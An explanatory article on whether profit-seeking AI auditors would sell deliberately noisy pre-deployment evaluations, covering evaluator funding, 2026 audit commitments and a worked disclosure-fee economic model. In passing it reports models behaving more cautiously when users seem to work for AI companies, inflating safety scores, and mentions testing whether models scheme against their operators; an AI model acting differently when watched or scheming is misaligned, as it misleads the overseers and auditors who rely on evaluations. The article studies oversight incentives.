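# Would Profit-Seeking AI Auditors Sell Noisy Audits? Incentives in Paid Pre-Deployment Evaluation

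## Who evaluates AI models before release, and who pays?

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model before its developer releases it to customers. Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a pathogen. Others check whether the model refuses harmful requests, keeps to its task and behaves the same way when nobody seems to be watching. Developers run most of these tests themselves, but they also give early access to outside organisations, called evaluators, that test the model and report what they find.

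An audit checks a claim for people who will rely on the answer. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with agreed rules and signs an opinion for shareholders who cannot inspect the books. An AI auditor checks a developer's claim that its safeguards work, which means examining the company as well as the model. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, this could require access to the model's internal parameters, the developer's own test results, incident reports and transcripts of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. There is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit, and many people in the field use "audit"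 and "evaluation" interchangeably.

A good result is worth money to the developer because buyers, investors, regulators and the public read it. Companies that buy AI systems use assessments to choose between vendors. Investors have their own reasons to want an outside opinion. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that the leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share offering combined a path to a valuation above $2 trillion with a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Regulators and the public know far less than the developer, which cannot publish everything because some of the information would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can see the confidential material and report a conclusion. Parts of today's evaluation practice, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*,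 grew out of efforts to market new models by their scores on coding and mathematics tests.

### Where evaluators get their money

The most familiar arrangement outside AI is the equivalent of developer-pays, in which the company being assessed hires and pays the assessor. Accredited assurance firms, whose competence and impartiality have been checked by another body, brought this model to AI from cybersecurity and accounting. One of them, Schellman, is a for-profit company that assesses other companies' technology and now sells AI assurance. The AICPA, the professional body for accountants in the United States, has entered the same market. With the company AIUC, it offers a package that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a firm's security controls, with a certificate for AI agents that involves technical retesting every quarter.

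Consultancies also sell evaluations. Curi reported that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. A client who commissions a test before signing a contract to buy a system wants to know its faults, while a developer preparing to launch a product is ambivalent about having them found.

The largest sum comes from a partnership between Anthropic and Accenture, the listed consulting group. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming, testing safeguards and assessing alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. These sums are investments in capacity, not fees for assessments, so they don't show what Anthropic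 pays Accenture for any given piece of work. Anthropic also acknowledged that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation."

METR, a California nonprofit that assesses the risks of frontier models (the most capable at any given time), is funded by donations and says it takes no money from frontier developers. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining models, are also nonprofits. Nonprofits have no shareholders, but they can charge for their services and may come to depend on the income. Apollo Research, a London organisation best known for testing whether models scheme against the people who run them, began under a nonprofit sponsor in 2023, but that does not establish who pays for its work today.

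Governments fund a third group of evaluators, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute has no fee to lose if a report displeases a developer, but it often depends on developers' willingness to give it early access to models, which gives them some leverage.

Some evaluators are companies backed by investors. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, raised venture capital in 2025 from a group that included Anthropic. Such a firm can afford to test a model without charging for it, but its investors expect a return, and its most likely customers are companies that build or use AI. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) warned of financial incentives and conflicts of interest among private evaluators such as Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also ranks their models. The paper said that biased evaluations could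 arise even when everyone acted in good faith.

| Evaluator | Seeks profit? | Main source of money | Do developers pay it to evaluate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No | Donations | No, by its own statement |
| SecureBio | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Transluce | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Apollo Research | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Government budget | No |
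| Goodfire | Yes | Investors and customers | Unconfirmed |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Yes | Consulting clients | Fee terms with Anthropic unconfirmed |
| Schellman and similar firms | Yes | Fees from the companies they assess | Yes |

The gaps in the last column matter because the economic argument about noisy tests depends on the payment recorded there. Guessing the missing entries from an organisation's legal form would be a mistake.

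Evaluators and developers are also linked by personal relationships and a shared job market, which a rule against fees would not remove. Curi reported that critics of METR objected to two such connections. A lead outside investigator of a security incident involving OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that former employees of a developer are well placed to judge its models.

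### From pledges to deadlines, September to December 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, AI developers in the United States mostly chose their own outside evaluators and made separate arrangements with them. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of its models. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. At Anthropic, they would see about as much as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings with some redactions.

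Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the plan to seat auditors among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo similarly said that people who have a desk and a badge, and who enjoy the Friday drinks, find it hard to criticise their hosts. This concern is separate from the one about fees and applies equally to unpaid evaluators.

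OpenAI proposed its own voluntary scheme in the same week, after identifying six new incidents in which its models had misbehaved. Such incidents would be reported publicly, with third-party auditors for the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that such efforts were good but that relying on companies' goodwill was insufficient. The White House wanted the industry to agree on a way of policing itself. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September.

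Eleven days later President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document uses "super intelligence", the president's preferred term, to mean AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The text fills one page, with a second for the signatures. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirement (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Amodei told reporters that it was only a start.

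Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories promised. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. The second is an internal team that checks that these controls work. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that separately assesses the controls, the monitoring and the detection of problems. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the other three layers and receives their reports. The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

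In the third layer, an outsider has to judge whether a developer's controls operate as intended. This is narrower than the word "audit" may suggest, because it concerns the company's processes, and a developer could satisfy it without commissioning a test of each new model. The reports go to a committee of the developer's own board. The arrangement is supposed to give customers and the public confidence, but the four layers do not include publication.

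The accord also does not define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the signatories had not settled who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman and is an interested party, since strict entry requirements would favour firms that already hold accreditation. But the omission is real, and Desai illustrates it well. A developer hires a firm, the two agree on a narrow scope, and the firm issues a favourable report. Even if everything in the report is correct, a customer may take it for an endorsement of the whole system.

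In the absence of a common definition of an independent evaluator, Anthropic wrote its own. Under its criteria, an evaluator should have expertise in frontier models, own no equity in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that on 15 October it began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It also listed SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

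These criteria are stricter than anything in the accord, but they affect evaluators unevenly. Accenture is so large that even a generous contract with one developer would make up a small part of its revenue. The same contract could keep a ten-person nonprofit alive, and the nonprofit would then be dependent by any reasonable reading. The equity rule covers the evaluator's shares in the developer, whereas in Goodfire's case a developer owns part of a firm that might evaluate models. Developers can also support evaluators without paying them a fee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) mentions that Anthropic supplied the six METR staff with equipment and workspace. These are a modest benefit and probably unavoidable on security grounds. Access to the internal tools is worth much more to a research organisation, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

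Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI was also starting to work with more evaluators, and records doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. On 5 November, METR published an early product of the Anthropic arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The published version contains redactions that Anthropic required.

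The accord had set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the government's AI task force. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that each company had agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. Stan lists SpaceX as a signatory where the September reports listed xAI; Elon Musk leads both. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

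Oddly, each developer is to hire its auditor at least a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will check. Unless a company moves faster than it promised, it and its auditor will negotiate scope, precision and reporting with no outside benchmark for the contract. The commitment is only to hire an auditor, so a developer could satisfy it with an evaluator that charges nothing, such as METR. But METR has six people at Anthropic and there are six signatories, so much of the new demand will probably go to firms that charge.

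### Noise, inflation, coarse grades and measurement error

A paid audit can be uninformative for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose five of ten models are sound and five are flawed, and a customer values a sound model at 100 and a flawed one at 0. A model picked at random is then worth 50. A model's score is its expected value given its test result. If the test is accurate, every sound model scores 100 and every flawed one scores 0.

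A noisy test does not fully separate sound models from flawed ones. For example, it might place four sound models and one flawed one in group A, and the remaining sound model and four flawed ones in group B. Models in group A are worth 80 on average and models in group B are worth 20, so those are their scores. The scores are right on average, because five models at 80 and five at 20 average 50, as do the true values. A customer who pays 80 for each model in group A gets fair value over many purchases, but cannot tell which model in the group is flawed.

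An inflated score overstates quality on average. If the evaluator reports 95 for the models in group A, a trusting customer overpays by 15. A customer who has learned the evaluator's habits will subtract the 15 and get 80. Inflation therefore earns money only while some customers fail to correct for it. With noise, a customer can know exactly how the test works and still be unable to correct the score.

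A model's safety score can be inflated without anyone being dishonest. Researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be, and found that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but if a model is more cautious with evaluators than with ordinary users, the evaluators will overrate its safety.

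A coarse grade omits detail that the evaluator has measured. Suppose three models block 99, 95 and 91 of every 100 attacks, and the evaluator reports "pass, above 90" for each. A second run would produce the same three passes, so the loss of detail is not due to chance. A hospital that would use any of the three models loses nothing, but one that would reject the third cannot tell from the grade which model that is. For that hospital, the coarse grade has the same effect as noise, and the economic theory treats the two alike.

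Ordinary measurement error is the imprecision that remains even when an evaluator does its best. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests, and the evaluator tries 100 of them. Chance alone typically moves the result by about three points, so one run may give 87 percent and the next 93. With 400 requests, the typical error falls to about 1.5 points. More testing takes time and money, and some error is too expensive to remove. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how much a model's responses vary from prompt to prompt. In an older essay on its own testing, Anthropic warned that people can be tempted to read too much into the number any evaluation produces.

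Measurement error and deliberate noise can look identical in an audit report. Measurement error persists because precision is expensive or the science is young, whereas an evaluator keeps deliberate noise because it earns more that way. An imprecise audit is therefore weak evidence of a bad incentive, especially in a field this new. Better evidence would be that an evaluator could have made its test more precise at little cost, chose not to, and earned more under its contract as a result.

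In 2022 the economists Ali, Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel described a danger of seller-paid testing that is less obvious than the inflated scores most critics of developer-pays audits expect. In their model, a profit-seeking tester may deliberately choose an imprecise test and charge the seller of an asset for disclosing the score, even though every score is honest and every buyer understands the test. If their result carries over to AI, neither laws against false statements nor an evaluator's reputation for honesty would prevent this. Boards and customers would read truthful reports that failed to separate dangerous models from safe ones. Do the contracts that six developers have promised to sign by the end of December 2026 create this incentive, and if so, how strong is it?

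## Why would a developer buy a test that does not pay on average?

An evaluator's ability to charge for a score depends on what buyers infer when they see no score. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Each box holds from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and buyers know that he knows. He may print the number on the box or leave the box blank, but he may not print a false one.

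Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and buyers at first pay for 50, the average, when a box is blank. Any seller with more than 50 apples then does better to print the number. The remaining blank boxes hold about 25 apples on average, so buyers cut their price, and sellers with more than 25 start labelling too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends only when buyers treat a blank box as an empty one. Vague labels don't stop it. As Grossman pointed out, "at least six apples" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

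Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold but not misreport them. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, a response Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and his best reply is to disclose everything that matters to their decision. Milgrom noted that the argument requires that buyers can detect when something is missing. It can fail if the salesman might honestly have nothing to report.

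A seller who has not tested a product may look the same to buyers as one who is hiding a bad result. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) gives the example of a doctoral student who enters the job market with no journal decision to show. Employers cannot tell whether a journal rejected the student's paper, has yet to reply or never received it, so a rejected student can pass for one who is still waiting.

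Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that whether such a seller tests depends on the disclosure rule, but in the opposite direction from the one a regulator might expect. The seller tests and discloses if disclosure is voluntary, but does not test if the law requires disclosure of any result. Under the mandatory rule, buyers know that a seller with no result to show must have skipped the test, so they don't treat silence as a bad sign and they pay the average price. Under the voluntary rule, silence may conceal a bad result, so buyers are as suspicious of a seller who skipped the test as of one who failed it. This finding applies only to rules about disclosure, and a rule that also required the test would remove the option of skipping it.

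### The model

Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues (2022), in *How to Sell Hard Information*, added an outside evaluator that designs the test and sells it for profit. In their model, an owner wants to sell an asset. Neither the owner nor the buyers know its value, but they all know which values are possible and how likely each one is. (An owner who already knows the value faces a different problem.) Two buyers bid against each other, which pushes the price up to the asset's expected value given what they have learned. The evaluator has no rivals, spends nothing on running the test and can be trusted to run the test it has announced. In an AI audit, the owner is the developer and the asset is its AI model.

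The moves come in this order:

1. The evaluator announces a test, a testing fee and a disclosure fee. The owner and the buyers see all three.
2. Chance fixes the asset's value, which nobody observes.
3. The owner decides whether to pay the testing fee. If the owner pays, the evaluator runs the test and gives the owner the score.
4. The owner decides whether to pay the disclosure fee. If the owner pays, buyers see the score as hard information, which the owner could have withheld but not forged.
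5. The buyers bid, and the higher bidder gets the asset.

When buyers see no score in the fourth step, they cannot tell whether the owner skipped the test or took it and hid the result, and the whole argument depends on this ambiguity.

AI developers usually sell access to a model, often at a posted price, rather than selling the model once to the highest bidder, and a better reputation brings more customers. DeMarzo and colleagues show that the same mathematics can cover this case. If customers' tastes are evenly spread, the number who buy at a fixed price rises in proportion to the quality they expect, so the seller cares about expected quality just as the owner of a single asset does. The analogy is weaker when the audience makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to allow a release.

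### Why the owner loses the fees on average

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Its expected value before any test, called the prior mean, is 0.5, and the owner would sell it for that price if there were no evaluator.

Now suppose the evaluator offers an accurate test, and the owner takes it, discloses a score of 1 and hides a score of 0. Buyers understand this, so they pay 1 when they see the score and 0 when they see nothing. Each happens half the time, so the average price is still 0.5.

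A cleverer disclosure policy does not raise the average price. Suppose the owner hides half of the good scores along with the bad ones, perhaps to make silence look less suspicious. The owner then discloses a quarter of the time and sells for 1. When the owner stays silent, the asset is worth 1 in a third of cases and 0 in the rest, so buyers pay 1/3. The average price is (1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × 1/3), which is again 0.5.

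The same holds for any test and any policy, as long as buyers correctly anticipate what the owner does. Buyers who draw correct inferences neither overpay nor underpay on average, so the average price equals the average value, and the fees come out of that fixed amount. With a disclosure fee of 0.3, an owner who discloses half the time pays 0.15 on average, plus the testing fee, without raising the average price. Ali and colleagues point out that the owner's payoff and the evaluator's revenue always add up to the prior mean.

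This is partly because the model leaves out two possible benefits of a test. In the model, a score doesn't help anyone use the asset better or discourage anyone from making a bad one. A good safety audit could do both, which might give a developer an honest reason to pay for it. Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues excluded these benefits to find out whether an evaluator could make money without them. It can, so they concluded in a 2020 working version of *How to Sell Hard Information* that a profitable certification industry is not in itself evidence that certification leaves anyone better off. Adding the benefits back would not necessarily make the test accurate, because the evaluator would still choose it for revenue.

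### Why refusing is not believable

The owner would like to promise not to take the test and be believed. Buyers would then treat silence as uninformative and pay 0.5, all of which the owner would keep. But if buyers believed the promise, the owner would be tempted to break it.

Suppose the test is accurate, the disclosure fee is 0.3 and buyers are sure that the owner has not tested. If the owner secretly tests and the score is 0, the owner says nothing and still sells for 0.5, because buyers suspect nothing. If the score is 1, the owner pays 0.3 to disclose it, sells for 1 and keeps 0.7, which is 0.2 more than the owner would get by staying silent. A score of 1 comes up half the time, so the secret test is worth 0.1 on average, and the owner would pay a testing fee of 0.08 to take it.

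Ali described this move as "upside with no downside" in slides also titled *How to Sell Hard Information*, which present joint work with Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel. Buyers can work this out as well as the owner can, so at a testing fee of 0.08 they won't believe that any owner has skipped the test, even one who promised to skip it.

They might suspect the owner of testing only some of the time. But this suspicion lowers the price when the owner discloses nothing, which makes testing more attractive to the owner. The table gives the figures for the same accurate test and disclosure fee of 0.3.

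| Probability buyers put on the owner having tested | Price after silence | Average gain from testing, before the testing fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| One half | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 |

Owners gain least from testing when buyers trust them completely, so a testing fee low enough to make testing worthwhile for them makes it worthwhile for every other owner too. At any fee below 0.1, this leaves only one equilibrium. An equilibrium is a stable pattern of behaviour in which everyone does as well as they can given what the others do, and buyers' beliefs about the owner are correct. In this one, the owner always tests, discloses a score of 1 and hides a score of 0, and buyers pay nothing when no score is disclosed. With a testing fee of 0.08, the evaluator collects 0.23 on average and the owner keeps 0.27, a little over half of what the owner would have without the evaluator.

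Ali and colleagues prove the general version, which they call the participation constraint. Write t for the testing fee, d for the disclosure fee, s for the score and μ for the prior mean. The owner tests with certainty in every equilibrium if

t < E[max(0, s − μ − d)]

where E stands for the average over all the scores the test might produce. The expression in brackets is what the owner gains from a secret test when buyers expect none. A score is worth disclosing only if it beats the prior mean by more than the disclosure fee, and the owner ignores any other. In the example, a score of 1 contributes 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and a score of 0 contributes nothing, so the average is 0.1. If the testing fee is at or above this limit, there is an equilibrium in which the owner never tests and the evaluator earns nothing.

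In the example, an accurate test that satisfies the condition earns just under 0.25, however the evaluator divides its charges between the testing fee and the disclosure fee. With no disclosure fee, the testing fee can go up to 0.25. Each increase of 0.1 in the disclosure fee lowers that limit by 0.05, but it also brings in 0.05 on average because the owner pays the disclosure fee half the time. Once the disclosure fee reaches 0.5, even a free test no longer guarantees any revenue.

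Noise weakens the temptation to test in secret. If the disclosure fee is 0.2, a secret accurate test is worth 0.15 to an owner whom buyers trust. A secret noisy test that scores 0.8 or 0.2 with equal odds is worth only 0.05, because its good score is just 0.1 above the 0.7 needed to make disclosure worthwhile. In this example, an evaluator that could charge only for running the test would therefore have no reason to add noise. Any profit from noise has to come from the disclosure fee, which the owner will pay more often if more of the scores are worth disclosing.

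### One contract can have two outcomes

If the evaluator in the example raises its testing fee from 0.08 to 0.2 and leaves the disclosure fee at 0.3, whether the owner buys a test depends on what buyers expect. If buyers expect a test, they pay nothing when the owner discloses no result. The test is then worth 0.35 to the owner before the testing fee and 0.15 after it, and the evaluator earns 0.35 from both fees. If buyers expect no test, they pay 0.5 when the owner discloses no result. A secret test is then worth only 0.1 before the testing fee, so the owner doesn't buy it and the evaluator earns nothing. The buyers' expectations turn out to be right in both cases, and the model doesn't determine which case will occur under this contract.

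The gap is widest for the contract that looks most lucrative. Suppose the evaluator charges 0.49 for an accurate test and nothing for disclosure. If buyers expect the owner to test, an untested asset sells for 0, so the owner will pay the fee to avoid that, and the evaluator collects almost the asset's whole value. But if buyers expect no test, testing in secret is worth only 0.25 to the owner, who therefore won't buy the test, and the evaluator collects nothing.

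Making the test free does not remove the problem if the disclosure fee is high. At a disclosure fee of 0.6, the accurate test has one equilibrium in which the owner discloses every score of 1 and the evaluator earns 0.3 on average. In another, the owner discloses nothing, because buyers who never expect to see a score learn nothing from silence and pay 0.5, while an owner who disclosed a 1 would keep only 0.4. In an intermediate equilibrium, the owner discloses one in three scores of 1 and the evaluator earns 0.1. An evaluator therefore faces the risk that the owner never orders the test and the separate risk that the owner orders it but does not disclose the result.

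Proposition 1 in Ali and colleagues' paper extends these examples to any test the evaluator might design. The most an evaluator can collect is the prior mean minus the lowest possible value, which is 0.5 here. Suppose a test and its fees have an equilibrium in which the evaluator earns within a small amount ε of that maximum. Then they also have an equilibrium in which the evaluator earns at most δ√ε, where δ is a constant. This bound shrinks to zero as ε does, so a contract that could earn the evaluator nearly the maximum could also earn it almost nothing.

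### Should an evaluator plan for the worst?

When a contract has several equilibria, Ali and colleagues judge it by the one that earns the evaluator the least revenue. They call that revenue the contract's revenue guarantee and look for the test and fees that make it largest. This choice needs a defence because economists who study contract design more often assume that the designer gets the equilibrium it prefers.

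The authors give two reasons for the evaluator to be cautious. First, it can publish a test and a price list, but it may be unable to coordinate what the owner does with what buyers expect, so it may not know which equilibrium will follow. Second, the owner and the evaluator divide a fixed sum, so the worst equilibrium for the evaluator is the best one for the owner. Buyers break even on average in every equilibrium and have no reason to resist, so they and the owner may settle on the one that leaves the evaluator with the least.

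Two papers from autumn 2026 partly support this, though both study somewhat different markets. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) examines sellers who face an uncertain cost of disclosure. When such a market has one equilibrium with full unravelling and another with partial disclosure, the unravelling one fails neologism-proofness, which is roughly the requirement that an equilibrium survive if sellers can make new, credible statements about themselves. Only the equilibrium with the highest price for sellers who disclose nothing passes. Evaluators fear this kind of outcome, although no evaluator sets the costs in that part of the analysis.

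*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) includes a certifier that sets a fee. Below a critical fee, every firm buys certification. At the critical fee, a second equilibrium appears in which some firms stay out and the certifier's revenue drops abruptly rather than gradually. The certifier always does better with some fee strictly below the critical one. The testing fee in the example stays under 0.1 for the same reason.

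Planning for the worst may still be too pessimistic, because evaluators can make the favourable equilibrium more likely by advertising, signing up well-known clients and persuading buyers to ask for a score. DeMarzo and colleagues describe a more mechanical method for a market with many sellers, some of whom face higher testing costs than others. A certifier can commit to a quantity, for instance by hiring a fixed number of inspectors, and let its fee adjust until sellers fill the places. This eliminates the low-turnout equilibrium and gives the certifier the one it prefers.

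The model gives an evaluator a reason to add noise only if the evaluator is cautious about which equilibrium will occur. Ali and colleagues show that an evaluator sure of its best equilibrium can do no better than an accurate test with a high testing fee and no disclosure fee. The certifier in DeMarzo and colleagues' model also prefers more informative tests at any given level of turnout, because they make buyers think worse of sellers who disclose nothing, which makes sellers willing to pay more. It needs only a single upfront fee.

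The evaluator also has little reason to add detail. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a simple pass/fail test can earn the certifier as much as a finer one, since its revenue depends only on how many sellers take the test and on the price of an asset when no result is disclosed. In Ali and colleagues' model, an evaluator can also collect the full amount, in its best equilibrium, with a two-score test that is free to take and expensive to disclose. An optimistic evaluator would have no motive to mix good assets with bad ones, but it might report less than it knows about the good ones.

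Few evaluators would be sure of either the best or the worst outcome. Suppose an evaluator cares only about average revenue and can offer one of two contracts for the asset worth 0 or 1. The first is an accurate test with a testing fee of nearly 0.5, which earns that amount if buyers expect a test and nothing if they don't. The second is the noisy test with the highest revenue guarantee, about 0.32. The accurate test is the better choice if the evaluator thinks there is more than about a 63 percent chance that buyers will expect a test. A newcomer unknown to buyers would find it fairly hard to be that confident, but a firm whose reports customers already ask for would not.

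AI evaluators at the end of 2026 have some reason to expect that they will avoid the first kind of failure, in which nobody orders their services. The six signatories have promised to hire auditors, so customers will expect audits and may distrust a developer that has none. An evaluator that collects its whole fee in advance could then charge a high price and would have little to gain from making its audits noisy.

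The promises are less help to an evaluator that depends on disclosure fees. They cover neither publication nor a test of each new model, so a customer who sees no score for a model still cannot tell whether the developer skipped the test or hid the result. DeMarzo and colleagues' remedy of committing to a quantity is also harder to apply with six obvious clients than with hundreds, because one developer staying away leaves a noticeable share of the places empty. Worst-case planning is therefore a reasonable assumption for an evaluator paid on publication, but a doubtful one for an evaluator that has already been paid under a signed contract.

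## Why is the most profitable test a noisy one, sold by a disclosure fee?

The asset is again equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and the evaluator charges only for disclosure. With an accurate test, the evaluator is guaranteed about 0.25, because the owner pays a fee of just under 0.5 half the time. A higher fee guarantees nothing, so the evaluator can earn more only if the owner pays more often. The owner already pays whenever the asset is good, so any additional sales must come from bad assets.

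Ali and colleagues make that sale by adding a third score. Suppose there are 18 assets, nine good ones worth 1 and nine bad ones worth 0. The test gives eight of the bad assets a score of 0 and six of the good ones a score of 1. The other four assets all score 3/4, which is their average value because three of them are good and one is bad.

An owner who discloses a score of 3/4 sells the asset for 3/4 and, after a fee just under 1/2, keeps a little over 1/4. An owner who stays silent gets nothing, because buyers take silence to mean a score of 0. So ten of the 18 assets, rather than nine, bring in a disclosure fee, and the guarantee rises to 10/18 × 0.5, or about 0.278.

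The extra revenue comes from one bad asset in nine. This reduces what the owner keeps on average to about 0.222, from 0.25 under the accurate test at the same fee. An evaluator could produce these scores by running an accurate test and then adding randomness to the results. Running too few trials would have a similar effect, because some bad assets would pass by luck and some good ones would fall short of full marks.

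### How much mixing is too much?

If letting one bad asset in nine through raises revenue, letting more through might seem to raise it further. Suppose there are ten assets, five good and five bad, and the test gives a score of 0 to four bad ones, 3/4 to one bad and three good ones, and 1 to two good ones. If the owner discloses every score above 0, the evaluator collects the fee on six of the ten assets and earns 0.3.

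But there is now another equilibrium, in which buyers expect owners to disclose only scores of 1. The undisclosed assets are the four that scored 0 and the four that scored 3/4. Three of these eight are good, so buyers pay 3/8 for an undisclosed asset. An owner with a score of 3/4 would keep only about 1/4 after paying the fee to disclose it, so the owner stays silent, as buyers expected. Owners pay the fee for only two assets in ten, and the evaluator earns 0.1, less than half of what the accurate test guarantees.

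The evaluator therefore has to keep the mixed group small enough that an owner with a score of 3/4 would disclose it even if buyers expected silence. Write p for the share of bad assets that score 3/4. For the score to be honest, the share of good assets that get it must be 3p. With a disclosure fee of d, the condition is

3/4 − d > 3p / (1 + 3p)

The left side is what the owner keeps by disclosing a score of 3/4. The right side is the price of an asset with no disclosed score when the owner discloses only scores of 1. With a fee just under 1/2, the condition holds for any p below 1/9, which is where the example with 18 assets comes from. A lower fee would allow more mixing but reduce the guarantee. At a fee of 0.45, the evaluator could raise p to almost 1/7, but the guarantee would fall to about 0.257.

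Ali and colleagues call this a cross-equilibrium constraint. The evaluator gives up some revenue in the equilibrium that will occur to rule out a worse one.

### From three scores to a continuum

Using more distinct passing scores lets the evaluator pass more bad assets without creating a bad equilibrium. Suppose there are 64 assets, half of them good. The test gives 27 of them a score of 0, nine a score of 2/3, twelve a score of 5/6 and sixteen a score of 1. With a fee just under 1/2, the owner discloses 37 of the 64 scores, and the guarantee is about 0.289.

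The constraint now applies at each passing score below 1. If buyers expected the owner to hide scores of 2/3 and below, the 36 silent assets, six of them good, would sell for 1/6 each. The owner would keep the same amount by disclosing a score of 2/3 and paying the fee of 1/2, so at any slightly lower fee the owner would rather disclose. If buyers expected the owner to hide 5/6 as well, the 48 silent assets, 16 of them good, would sell for 1/3 each, which again equals the score minus the fee.

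The paper goes straight from three scores to the limit, but the cases in between follow from its constraint. With k evenly spaced passing scores, the share of assets that fail is (k/(k + 1)) to the power k. That is 1/2 for one passing score, 4/9 for two and 27/64 for three, and it approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as k grows.

In the limit, the owner is on the edge between disclosing and hiding at every passing score s:

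s − d = E[s′ | s′ ≤ s]

The right side is the average of all scores at or below s, which is what buyers would pay for a silent asset if the owner hid exactly those scores. This condition determines the shape of the test. Let G(s) be the share of assets that score s or less, and let A(s) be the area under G between 0 and s. Integration by parts shows that the average on the right equals s − A(s)/G(s), so the condition becomes

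d = A(s) / G(s)

G(s) is also the rate at which the area A(s) grows as s rises. The area therefore grows at a constant proportional rate of 1/d, and only an exponential function does that. The solution is G(s) = αe^(s/d) for some constant α. No asset can score above 1, so G(1) = 1, and with d = 1/2 this gives

G(s) = e^(2(s − 1)) for scores from 1/2 to 1

At s = 1/2 the formula gives 1/e. All the assets in that bottom group score 0, because no owner would pay 1/2 to disclose a lower score.

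The evaluator collects the fee on the other 63 percent of assets, so the guarantee is 0.5(1 − 1/e), or about 0.316. Every good asset passes. A bad asset fails with probability 2/e, or about 74 percent, so about one in five passing assets is bad. Higher passing scores are more common than lower ones, and about 62 percent of passing assets score above 3/4.

Ali and colleagues also explain the result with a demand curve, which shows the lowest probability of disclosure in any equilibrium at each disclosure fee. The evaluator's guaranteed revenue is the fee multiplied by that probability. If some equilibria with less disclosure exist only at noticeably higher fees, the evaluator can mix in more bad assets before any of those equilibria becomes possible at the fee it charges. The exponential test mixes in as many as it can before that happens. At a fee of exactly 1/2, every disclosure rate from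 0 to 63 percent is possible in some equilibrium, but at a slightly lower fee only the highest rate is possible.

### The result for any asset

The general result covers assets with any range of possible values. Let L be the lowest possible value, H the highest and μ the prior mean. Proposition 2 in Ali and colleagues' paper has four parts:

- One of the best contracts always uses a "step-exponential-step" test. Some assets share a single failing score, others receive exponentially distributed passing scores, and a last group may share a single top score.
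- Every best contract has a disclosure fee above zero.
- The testing fee is above zero if, and only if, some scores exceed μ + d.
- The guarantee is at most (H − μ)(1 − e^(−(μ − L)/(H − μ))), and it reaches this limit when L and H are the only possible values.

In a test of this form, the disclosure fee equals the gap between the failing score and the lowest passing score. The testing fee equals the share of assets that get the top score times the amount by which that score exceeds μ + d. This is the highest testing fee the evaluator can charge before an equilibrium without testing appears.

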